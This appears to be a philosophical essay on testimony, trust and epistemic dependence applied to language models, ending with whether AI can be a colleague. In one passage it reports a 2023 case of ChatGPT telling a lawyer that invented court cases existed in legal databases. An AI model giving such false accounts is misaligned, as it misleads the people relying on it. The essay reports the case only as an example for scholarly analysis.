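# Human-AI Collectives and AI as a Colleague: The Social Epistemology of Working with Language Models

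## Why knowers depend on one another, and what language models change

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another. The traditional theory of knowledge pictures a single person who perceives, remembers and reasons. Social epistemologists start from the observation that most of what that person knows came from others, such as teachers, doctors, newspapers and colleagues. They call this source *testimony*: one person tells another that something is so, and the hearer treats being told as a reason to believe it.

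Philosophers developed the theory of testimony for human speakers. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, now supply many of the answers that people do, and research groups give them a growing share of the work. Whether the theory also applies to language models depends on what it requires of human speakers.

### Epistemic dependence

Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

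Suppose person A has evidence for some claim, p. Person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p too. B is epistemically dependent on A, because B's belief rests on reasons that A holds and B cannot check. B does have evidence about A, for instance that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig denies that this is evidence for p, since the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A's research. He grants in a footnote that someone might use the word "evidence" differently, and retreats to the weaker claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's, which is enough for most of his argument.

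When B relies on A, B may lack the training to repeat A's inquiry, and may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and suspects he could never possess the evidence for relativity, but he believes the theory anyway. He thinks this is rational, because the alternative absurdly implies that the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be.

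Hardwig concludes from this that a rational layperson usually ought not to make up their own mind on matters where experts exist, a view many philosophers dislike. The layperson can raise an objection, but only people with A's training can tell whether it is a good one. Asking other experts about A helps, but the layperson then depends on those experts too. However, a layperson can be justified in refusing to defer if there are signs that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief if possible.

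Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig's example is a three-and-a-half-page physics article from 1983 with 99 authors. It reports an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center that looked for short-lived "charmed" particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

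Hardwig uses a simplified case of five people to ask who knows a result. A knows m, and B knows n. C knows that m implies o and accepts m from A. D knows that n and o together imply p, and accepts n from B and o from C. E accepts p from D. None of them has all the evidence for p. Simple arithmetic (not Hardwig's) illustrates the risk of error. The argument for p rests on four claims: m, n and the two implications. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With twenty such claims, it falls to 36%. E hears only from D and may not know how many claims p depends on.

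Hardwig lets the reader conclude either that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or that the community of five knows p although no single member does.

Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* recounts the view of Adler, Fricker and Goldman that hearers ordinarily have plenty of indirect evidence of their own for believing what they are told, such as several reports of the same thing, signs of sincerity and competence, or an expert's record of successful predictions. Miller replies with a pair of cases. A scientist believes a colleague whose evidence is sound, and on another occasion believes a colleague whose evidence is defective in a way the scientist can't detect. The scientist has the same evidence about the colleague both times, but only the first belief is knowledge. Miller concludes that part of what justifies the belief must lie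 with the colleague. The argument is good but perhaps not decisive, since a critic could answer that the second belief falls short of knowledge because of bad luck, not because it lacks justification.

In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig asked when B may reasonably believe that A has good reasons. As Rolin explains in *Trust in Science*, he answered that B needs evidence of A's character, specifically that A is honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. A rival answer is that B can rely on incentives, because even a selfish scientist will behave if fraud ruins careers. Hardwig replied that no institutions are "people-proof". Karen Frost-Arnold later added that peer reviewers do not audit every stage of a study, and that junior researchers often cannot retaliate against a collaborator who cheats them. Rolin thinks evidence of character and evidence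 about institutions supplement each other, which seems right for human scientists, who have both a character and a career.

### Four accounts of testimony

Hardwig's cases involve experts, but the same puzzle arises in ordinary exchanges. A visitor to a town asks a woman at a bus stop whether the number 12 has gone. She says it left five minutes ago, and he believes her and starts to walk. Most philosophers agree that he can learn from her that the bus has gone. Even David Hume, who wanted people to weigh testimony against experience, wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) explains that the dispute is over how and when such learning works.

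Reductionism holds that the visitor needs independent reasons to believe the woman, and that these ultimately come from perception, memory and inference. He has some reasons of this kind, since people at bus stops have usually told him the truth, she has no obvious motive to lie, and nobody else is waiting. But most hearers have tested very few of the people they believe, and small children have tested almost none.

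Anti-reductionists think listeners have a default right to believe what people tell them, without first gathering evidence that the speaker is reliable. On this view, they lose that right only if something seems wrong, for example if the speaker smirks or they can see that the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* links this position to a social picture of knowledge, on which people can learn as much as they do from testimony only because they belong to an epistemic community. Reductionists reply that such a right would license gullibility.

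On the assurance view, which Richard Moran among others has defended, the visitor's reason to believe the woman is the assurance she gives him. By telling him that the bus has gone, she takes responsibility for the claim and invites him to rely on her, and he may hold it against her if she made it up. Wet tyre marks at the kerb would also be evidence that a bus had left, but without anyone vouching for it. A critic will ask why her assurance should be a reason to believe, since a sincere and responsible person can be unreliable about buses, and vouching for a claim does not by itself make it more likely to be true.

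Jennifer Lackey focuses on the statement rather than the speaker. Suppose the woman is wrongly convinced that the electronic board above her is broken, but gives the visitor its answer as her own to get rid of him. She does not believe what she says, but because the board works, her statement is a reliable guide to the bus. On Lackey's view, the visitor can learn from it, provided he also has some reason of his own to accept it. Lackey's best-known case is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so the pupils come to know something the teacher does not believe. The accounts therefore give different results for machines, whose statements may be reliable although nobody vouches for them. Whether such statements are testimony at all is a further question.

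### Trust, reliance and epistemic communities

The visitor could have read the board himself. He would have been annoyed if it had been wrong, but if the woman had lied to him, he would have had a complaint against her. Annette Baier's 1986 analysis of trust builds on this difference. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform well. Trust, for Baier, adds an assumption of goodwill, so we can feel betrayed, not just disappointed, when the other person lets us down. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. They relied on him, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in one morning.

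Philosophers disagree about how far trust extends beyond individuals. Katherine Hawley thinks "reliance" better describes people's attitude towards groups and organisations. Torsten Wilholt argues that reliance alone is not enough with scientists, because accepting or rejecting a hypothesis always involves deciding how much uncertainty to tolerate. In his view, believing a scientist therefore also means trusting their moral judgment about which errors would do the most harm.

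Researchers seem to combine trust with a good deal of checking. Susann Wagenknecht, who did fieldwork with research groups, found that scientists rarely believe something only because a collaborator says so. They ask for clarification and notice how well the collaborator responds, compare the claim with what they already know, and look at affiliations and publications. How well these checks work depends on the scientists' own knowledge. Wagenknecht calls dependence "opaque" when the hearer lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence, and "translucent" when the hearer has the expertise but has left the work to someone else.

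Individuals can check only so much, and Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) places the main responsibility for checking on the group. An epistemic community is a group that produces and checks knowledge under shared standards. Longino argues that it needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and shared standards that critics can appeal to. The community must also change its beliefs in response to criticism over time, and its qualified members must have equal enough intellectual authority that arguments rather than rank settle matters. Agreement alone counts for little on this account, since a consensus that a field reached by ignoring some of its members would be spurious. A thousand subscribers who all believe the same newsletter are not an epistemic community in Longino's sense, even if the newsletter is accurate.

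### What a language model changes

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how far its prediction of the next word (or piece of a word) is from the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train it further on examples and graded answers so that it responds usefully to requests. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the trained model's parameters store a vast amount of information about the world, which users can draw out by asking questions.

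When a human collaborator answers a probing question well, that is some evidence of competence. A language model answers fluently on any subject, so its fluency is weaker evidence. Millions of people also use the same model, so a colleague's second opinion may have come from the same model as the first. The model has no reputation of its own to lose. Its developer does, but the model has no obvious counterpart to the fear of disgrace that is supposed to keep a selfish scientist honest.

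Marchal and colleagues apply Hardwig's point to AI, arguing that people already depend on others' expertise because nobody can master every subject, and that AI systems increasingly mediate their access to it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models reliably transmit information without having reasons for it, because people established the reasons in advance. This is a fair description of a model that reports the boiling point of ethanol, but it fits less well when a model runs a new experiment, and models now do a good deal of research work.

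The clearest figures come from the AI companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to track, among other things, how much AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, where the AI leads, it does most of a task from high-level prompts while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

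Anthropic's 26% figure is a small case of epistemic dependence, because anyone who cites it relies on a model's judgment about models. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation.

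OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, measured how often its agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, succeed when left alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main results of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. A researcher who learned to rely on an agent to check training runs would therefore be badly mistaken to rely on it equally for complex inference code.

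OpenAI stressed in a September post that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. To judge a result, they must redo some of the work, understand it well enough to criticise it, or accept it on other grounds. The scale of the work limits how often they can do the first two. IT之家 reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, and that about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

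## Deciding whether a model's output counts as testimony

A researcher who accepts a model's result without redoing the work depends on the model, much as B depends on A in Hardwig's account. But A has reasons for the claim, and philosophers disagree about whether a model has reasons for anything. If it has none, believing it may be more like reading a thermometer than believing a friend.

Whether a model's output counts as testimony affects what a user needs in order to believe it reasonably. Someone who reads a thermometer needs grounds for thinking it works. Anti-reductionists say that a hearer can believe a friend without such grounds, and can complain if the friend was careless. If a nurse asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug for an adult with weak kidneys and it answers 500 milligrams, she could be reading an instrument or taking someone's word.

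### Where the justification lies

In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco distinguishes generating knowledge, where people find something out by perceiving or reasoning, from transmitting it, where they learn it from someone else. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), he discussed four models of how generative AI might do either. On a natural reading, each gives a different account of where the nurse's justification comes from.

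On the external instrument model, the AI is a device outside the nurse, like the thermometer. She infers the dose herself from the device's output and what she knows about its track record. On the artificial agent model, the AI is more like a colleague who passes on what they know. Part of the justification for her belief about the dose then lies with the AI, so it matters whether the AI has good grounds for the dose as well as whether its answers tend to be right.

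The extended agent model treats the AI as part of the nurse's own thinking, like a notebook that a forgetful person consults all day. Her justification depends on how well she and the AI work as a unit, including whether she notices the AI's mistakes. Noller (2025) similarly treats language models as parts of extended human sense-making, and rejects both "artificial agent" and "mere instrument" as descriptions of them. On the group agent model, the nurse, the AI, a pharmacist and perhaps the whole hospital know the dose together. The justification lies in the group's procedures, such as a rule that the pharmacist checks every unusual dose.

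Greco suggests that a pluralistic approach might be best, with different models for different technologies. It seems at least as natural to choose the model according to how a technology is used. The same chatbot could be an instrument for a nurse who consults it once and an extension of the thinking of a nurse who works with it every day.

### The case against machine testimony

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds three common reasons for denying that an AI can testify: it has no intentions, nobody can hold it responsible, and it is not the kind of thing people can trust.

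Jennifer Lackey's position shows how firmly philosophers have tied testimony to people. She counts a communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information, or if a hearer reasonably takes it that way. The nurse does take the model's answer that way, so it seems to qualify. But Lackey also holds that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". She does not think passengers learn any less from them, and a passenger who finds out that the voice is automated still has her grounds for believing it. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program, not the computer.

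*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on commitments. The speaker must accept what follows from the claim, act accordingly and defend it if asked. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but is not about to flee. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to, and so cannot really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady think nobody can hold a machine responsible because it has no face or body that could show remorse, though they say their argument would work with any other reason.

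This argument works better against the claim that machines make assertions than against the claim that their outputs are evidence. If a thermometer has agreed with a good one every day for a year, its reading is a reason to believe something about the temperature, even if nobody vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that whoever reads the thermometer accepts responsibility for the reading. But the nurse could likewise accept responsibility for the dose by writing it on the chart in her own name, so requiring someone to accept responsibility would rule out very little.

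Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions and cannot bear responsibility. His complaint is that philosophers built these demands around human speakers, which leaves them with no way to describe what people learn from a chatbot. He also doubts that testimony always needs an intention to testify, since readers learn from Sylvia Plath's posthumous diaries although she did not write them for those readers. (The example shows less than he needs, because Plath still had beliefs and chose to write them down.)

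Freiman's solution is a separate concept, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge this way if an AI generates an output that states or implies a proposition, no other human takes a direct part in generating it, the person experiences the output much as they would experience being told by a human, and the proposition is true. A chatbot that reports the current number of vaccine doses from a World Health Organization database qualifies, but a recorded station announcement does not, because a person composed it in advance. Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves open how to divide it among them.

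Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020) uses the term "quasi-testimony" to allow that devices can testify under some conditions while remaining different from people. One difference it lists is that machine assertion is prescripted and cannot easily move to contexts for which nobody programmed it. That was a fair description of a satnav, but language models can follow a user from one subject to another. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, thinks the in-between category is unnecessary and uses an argument from deception to defend AI testimony outright.

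### Deception, face value and reporting

In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020), written before chatbots were common, Wheeler argues that some robots can testify. He assumes reliabilism, roughly the view that knowledge is true belief from a reliable method. A good thermometer and a good informant are both reliable, so reliability cannot separate instruments from testifiers. Wheeler proposes that only testifiers can deceive, and engineers can design robots to do so.

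The criterion has the odd consequence that if a developer made a model incapable of deceiving anyone, the nurse would have better reason than before to believe it but would no longer be getting testimony. *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* (Ganapini, 2021) describes another approach Wheeler considers, which is to look at how people treat robots. If people come to regard robots as honest or deceitful and form bonds with them, robots may in effect already be taking part in the practice of testimony.

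Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, doubts that chatbots such as ChatGPT can deceive, and shifts the question entirely to how the hearer treats the output. A user who takes an output at face value regards its source as a testifier, while one who uses it to draw some other conclusion regards the source as an instrument. People occasionally treat one another as instruments in this sense. According to a famous anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks just before the Great Depression, and concluded that it was time to sell.

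Ernest Sosa's theory requires an instrument to be reliable and its user to have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as its record or someone's recommendation. Iizuka replaces reliability with stability, because people can work out the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast but not from one that drifts at random. Chatbots can be useful in the same way. ChatGPT often used the wrong Japanese word for "reliabilism", but the wrong words came from a small set, so a translator who knew the pattern could substitute the right one. Treating a colleague like this would be rude, and it would be hard to learn enough about one person's quirks, whereas millions of people can probe the same chatbot and share what they find.

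However, users cannot assume that a chatbot will remain stable. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that developers may retrain or adjust it between sessions. A correction that worked before such a change could introduce an error afterward.

Edward Mark's talk at the UC Irvine conference treated a model as a reporter of what some speaker would say in reply to the prompt. On his account, the nurse has a justified belief about the dose if an authority on the subject has asserted it, the model reliably reports that assertion, and she justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter. This suits her case well, since drug references exist and her question is about what they contain. The account has trouble with new results, because when a model runs an experiment and reports the outcome, there may be no earlier assertion for it to report.

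Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects to the search for new categories altogether, because a new definition does little to help anyone decide which of two AIs to rely on and may leave out cases worth studying. Suppose a student gets essays on the Soviet collapse from several models and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realises that an AI wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony on Freiman's definition, because a person selected it.

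Bell proposes instead that we reason about AIs as if they were human testifiers, without saying that they are. The method adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. For the analogy to hold, the AI and the human must have similar observable features, and in the human those features must cause or ground the property in question. No known difference between the two can break that connection in the AI. The human need not be typical, so one can compare a medical AI that has a flat manner with an imagined doctor who lacks the usual emotional responses. Bell accepts that the method is a poor guide to questions about a model's internal make-up, such as what kind of training it needs before its outputs can justify a belief.

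Bell's example is the choice between two AIs that disagree. Bell thinks a layperson can use all the same evidence as with human experts: track records, signs of bias and whether other experts agree. Track records plainly carry over, but agreement is less straightforward, because two models may have learned from much of the same text. Bell lists training data among the features of AIs that have no human counterpart, yet judges that none of them affects this question. The approach is useful, but someone has to look for relevant differences between AIs and humans each time.

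### Whether chatbots assert anything

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the premise that most of these proposals share, and argue that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have minds and perform full-blown speech acts. Peter Graham presented and examined their case at the UC Irvine conference.

One argument for their conclusion starts from ordinary descriptions. We say that the model answered the nurse's question, and that it corrected itself when she asked whether it had allowed for the patient's weight. If these descriptions are literally true, the model understood what she asked, and it is hard to see how something without a mind could do that. An opponent can say that the descriptions are not literally true. Fintan Mallory, whose view Magnus discusses, thinks that people who read a chatbot's output as meaningful assertion are engaging in make-believe.

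Yunlong Cao gave a different reply at the same conference. Cao argued that experts can in principle verify any algorithm step by step, as they would a proof, so the algorithm itself best explains the output and nobody needs to bring in a mind. This seems too quick, because a full account of the nurse's neurons might also explain what she says, and few people would conclude that she has no beliefs. Cao could answer that nobody can check a brain the way one checks a proof, but it is unclear why that should decide whether something has a mind.

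The dispute is partly about the word "assert". Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people feel torn about whether machines assert anything. The nurse's model does assert if asserting is just presenting information as true, but it probably does not if asserting also means answering for the claim, as Brandom thinks. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* poses a choice between denying that these machines speak and adopting a broader notion of responsibility.

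Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models have no beliefs, no internal mechanisms for forming, holding or revising them, and no ability to monitor their own uncertainty. They describe text generation as a random walk. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far, and the computer draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In their view, this procedure distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. They use the name "Epistemia" for the resulting condition, in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. It persists even when the answers are accurate, because the user still has not judged them.

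The random-walk description is correct, but it does not explain what produces the probabilities. One could also assign a probability to the nurse's next word, given what she has said so far. Magnus reports a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on written records of Othello games and found compelling evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a general chatbot's answer about an Othello move will also reflect everything else people have written about Othello, including writing about Shakespeare's play. That is a reason to expect mistakes, but it does not show that the chatbot represents only text.

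The claim that models have no mechanism for revision fits poorly with how they now work. A coding agent writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error message and changes the program. OpenAI's agents could hardly have completed the research tasks they did without catching some mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard tools and document searches as layers on top of a language generator that cannot itself test a claim. But a chemist also tests claims with equipment outside her head, and what matters is that she changes her mind when the result goes against her. The agent changes its program in response to a test in much the same way.

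Language models revise claims within a task, but it is hard to say whether this amounts to belief, since it is doubtful how far they hold any claim from one task to another. A chemist who learns that a claim is false usually stays corrected, but a model that withdraws a claim in one conversation may repeat it in the next, because the correction exists only in the text of the first conversation unless someone stores it or retrains the model.

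Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that when a model produces the words "I'm not sure", they are a linguistic construction and not a signal of internal confidence. Users can test whether the model is wrong more often when it produces those words. If it is, the words carry information, whatever the mechanism. The worry about passive users does not depend on any of this. It also applies to human experts, since Hardwig's layperson receives an expert's conclusion without doing the inquiry behind it.

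### Trusting a model or only relying on it

Karen Jones, who built on Baier's account of trust, holds that trust is not an attitude people can adopt towards machinery. On this view, the nurse can only rely on the model, and if she trusts anyone, it is the people responsible for it, much as someone who trusts a bridge is trusting the engineers who built and maintain it.

Annalisa Coliva argued at the UC Irvine conference that accounts like this, which take trust between people as the standard, have difficulty explaining how trust in AI is possible, and she thinks they often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Her alternative, "hinge trust", draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of some certainties to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. A nurse who looks up a dose takes for granted that the numbers in drug references are not routinely made up, and without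 some such assumption she could hardly look anything up. This kind of trust does not seem to require goodwill from the trusted source, so the nurse could in principle extend it to a model.

Whether she should is a separate question, and Magnus thinks not. C. Thi Nguyen has described trust in objects as an unquestioning attitude, and Magnus argues that people ought not to take this attitude to chatbots. The argument goes through the ways in which people normally decide whether to believe a stranger's claim online:

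- A source's authority is no help, because a chatbot has no concern for the truth.
- Style is normally some guide, since people who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not the content is right.
- Plausibility can expose an absurd answer. ChatGPT once stated that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But a claim that merely sounds plausible may be a guess, and a chatbot does not mark its guesses.
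- Testing a source on familiar ground can mislead. ChatGPT could give a pretty good account of inductive risk and then a terrible one of this closely related thesis. With a person, it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did.
- Asking several chatbots adds little, and someone who consults traditional sources as well may wonder why they asked a chatbot at all.

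Magnus's examples come from the chatbots of 2023, and some of the argument is out of date. In one case from that year, ChatGPT told a lawyer that invented court cases were in legal databases, which it could not search. Models can now search databases and give the user a link to the case. This is also a good reason to ask one, since finding the right page is often the slow part. The points about style and familiar ground have held up better, and the uneven results of OpenAI's agents support the second.

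### The dose under each account

Suppose the nurse knows that the hospital checked the model's answers against its drug reference and that the model was nearly always right about doses. Almost every account then allows her to believe that the maximum dose is 500 milligrams. The table shows what each account requires and a change to the case that would alter its verdict.

| Account | What the nurse needs | What would change the verdict |
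|---|---|---|
| Instrument (Sosa) | The model is reliable about doses, and she has a basis for assuming so | She knows nothing about its record |
| Wheeler | The model is a reliable source; if it can also deceive, its answer is testimony | The model is unreliable about this drug |
| Freiman | The AI generates the true answer with no other human directly involved, and it reads like a colleague's message | A colleague picks one of several answers and forwards it |
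| Sparrow and Flenady | One or more people accept responsibility for the answer | Nobody does |
| Iizuka | The model is reliable, or its errors are stable and she knows how to correct for them | An update changes the pattern of errors |
| Mark | A drug reference gives the dose, and she has reason to think the model reports it reliably | No reference covers the case |
| Bell | She would be right to believe a human adviser with the same record | Some difference between people and models bears on the question |

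If the nurse has never seen the model tested, it matters in practice whether she treats its output as an instrument reading or as testimony. She would have no justification for believing a reading from an instrument she had never seen tested, but an anti-reductionist who counts the output as testimony could say that she may believe it by default. The anti-reductionist would also have to say that knowing the source is an untested chatbot is no reason for doubt, which is hard to accept when the output is a drug dose.

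The verdicts also differ if the model makes a regular mistake. Suppose it always gives the single dose when asked for the daily total, and the patient takes the drug three times a day. A nurse who knows this can multiply by three and learn the right figure from a wrong answer. Iizuka's account explains how the nurse learns it, but Mark's does not, because the model has misreported the reference.

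If the patient takes an unusual combination of drugs for which no authority has ever stated a dose, Mark's conditions are not met, however good the model is at working out such doses. On Wheeler's account or the instrument view, she could still be justified if the model had a good record on similar combinations. Sparrow and Flenady would ask who had agreed to take responsibility for the dose.

Calling the answer testimony does not make it more likely to be correct. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the model really did tell the nurse the dose, but people also tell nurses wrong doses. Whichever of these accounts is right, she has the same reason to check the dose if she has a drug reference at hand.

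## Deciding whether a model can be a colleague or a member of the community

A nurse can check a model's answer against a drug reference without deciding what the model is. But suppose her hospital gives the model a regular place on its medicines committee, where it summarises new trials, drafts recommendations and objects to other people's drafts. After a few months, the people on the committee start to call it a colleague. *AI as a colleague?* (Beisbart 2025), a call for papers for a workshop in Bern, suggests that we can consider AI applications epistemic agents as they learn and become more autonomous, and deal with them much as we deal with human partners. But it also lists as an open question whether current applications are "mere tools".

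The word "colleague" covers three statuses. The model contributes to the committee's work if its summaries and objections make a difference to what the committee recommends. It is a good colleague if the others have reason to value working alongside it. It is a member if the others owe its objections a reply and can hold it to account for its claims. People and groups often have one of these statuses without the others. The laboratory that measures patients' blood levels contributes to the recommendations but has no seat on the committee. The secretary may be everyone's favourite colleague but has no say about drugs. A pharmacist whom everyone dreads is still a member and can insist on a reply to an objection.

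### What makes a good colleague

Betzler and Löschke (2021), in *Collegial Relationships*, count two people as colleagues if they share at least two of three things: the content or area of their work, an institution or common purpose, and a level of status or responsibility. The model shares the committee's area of work and, on a generous reading, its purpose, so it might qualify as a colleague, though that would not make it a good one.

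Soldiers have given robots medals and military funerals. In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, Nyholm and Smids (2020) ask whether people who treat robots as valued colleagues are making a mistake. They begin by listing what we expect of a good colleague. In Pär Segerdahl's paraphrase on The Ethics Blog (2020), a good colleague works well with others towards shared goals, helps keep work pleasant, treats people with respect and supports them when they need it. Good colleagues also learn and develop together, turn up reliably, adapt to how others are doing, share work-related values and perhaps socialise a little.

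Most of what makes someone a good colleague is how they behave in particular situations at work, and Nyholm and Smids argue that robots can already manage much of this. They contrast colleagues with friends and romantic partners, whose inner lives matter more to us. If you learned that a friend had never cared about you, you would probably conclude that they were never really your friend. But someone who cheerfully covered your shifts was arguably still a good colleague, even if he turned out to have found you tedious.

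The argument applies fairly well to language models. A model is better company than a warehouse robot and is available at any hour. It does less well at learning together with its colleagues, because it may repeat a mistake a week after they corrected it.

The argument depends on the premise that colleagues care mainly about one another's behaviour. Segerdahl gives the example of a grocery store manager who advertised for someone who, in quotation marks, "likes people". Employers evidently hire for behaviour, but a manager and a fellow worker may want different things from the same person. Segerdahl worries that people will get used to such facades and forget that they are facades.

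### What colleagues give one another

In *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, Bieber and Unruh (2025) describe six goods that people get from collegial relationships that go well. Colleagues who keep things professional can offer each other solidarity and recognition. Those who become friends can add emotional support and personal appreciation, and those who work on something together can share the experience and the achievement. They argue that AI can provide most of these goods only in part, because it lacks robust autonomy (it cannot decide to resign, for instance), an inner life, and equal moral and political standing.

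When a pharmacist stays late to help a nurse with a report, the nurse values the help partly because the pharmacist put her own plans aside. A model may give better help, but it has no plans to put aside. The pharmacist's praise also means more because she knows from experience how hard such reports are to write. A model could infer from other reports that this one is unusually good, but Bieber and Unruh regard any empathy it then expresses as simulated.

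John Danaher has defended friendship with robots, arguing that being a friend means consistently behaving like one. Bieber and Unruh reply with the film *The Truman Show*, in which the hero's friends are actors. We would be upset to discover this about our own friends, even if they had played their parts perfectly.

They think AI does best at shared achievement. Succeeding as a team is worth more because teamwork is difficult. An AI that hands out the tasks and is never in a bad mood removes some of that difficulty, but learning to work with it adds some, so having an AI on the team could make its success worth more or less.

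The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI has no inner life. Bieber and Unruh admit that they cannot prove this, and point out that nobody can prove it of rocks or paintings either. The comparison does not help much, because nobody doubts that rocks lack an inner life. But they may not need proof. If the nurse has good reason to doubt that the model cares about her report, she has good reason to doubt that it is giving her what the pharmacist gives her. They also argue that future systems with inner lives would still be too unlike us to share our experiences fully, since they might have extra senses or several bodies. This is less convincing, because colleagues can dread the same deadline without having the same senses.

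Nyholm has since moved closer to this position, suggesting in 2024 that being a good colleague is a matter of degree and that robots may achieve it only to a small extent. Bieber and Unruh accept this, but add that AI faces hard limits, whereas human colleagues merely vary in ability and motivation. The two sides now seem to agree on most of what AI can do at work, but disagree about how much more than that co-workers have reason to want.

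Relationships between colleagues also benefit people outside them. At work people learn to compromise with others they did not choose, which Bieber and Unruh think makes them more capable citizens. Workers also get to know people with different backgrounds and political views. An AI could coach the nurse in negotiation, but it would then be her teacher, preparing her to deal with equals. It could also harm her relationships with her colleagues. If managers use the model to monitor staff, she may stop complaining to colleagues about working conditions. Even a perfectly patient model might make her colleagues seem moody and bothersome by comparison.

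In *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Juri Viehoff imagines an engineer who keeps the same role and job security while AI agents gradually replace every co-worker. Viehoff thinks the engineer loses both the solidarity of people who make something together and the solidarity of workers with a common interest in resisting exploitation. The second loss is hard to dispute, even for someone who thinks AI agents have feelings, because the employer controls the agents and they would not join a strike.

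In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson question whether working with an AI should even be called "collaboration". As Bieber and Unruh summarise their argument, real collaborators plan and decide together, while an AI acts as a surrogate for whoever uses it and does not set its own goals. A junior analyst rarely sets a project's goals either, but she can argue about them or leave the project.

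Bieber and Unruh propose the Principle of Strict Priority of Human Collegial Relationships for governments and industry leaders. When these decision-makers consider how a policy would affect collegial relationships, they should give strict priority to people's opportunities to form such relationships with other people. For example, a government deciding whether to let warehouses introduce talking humanoid robots could not count workers' new relationships with robots as making up for fewer relationships with people. It could still weigh efficiency and everything else, and it might end up allowing the robots.

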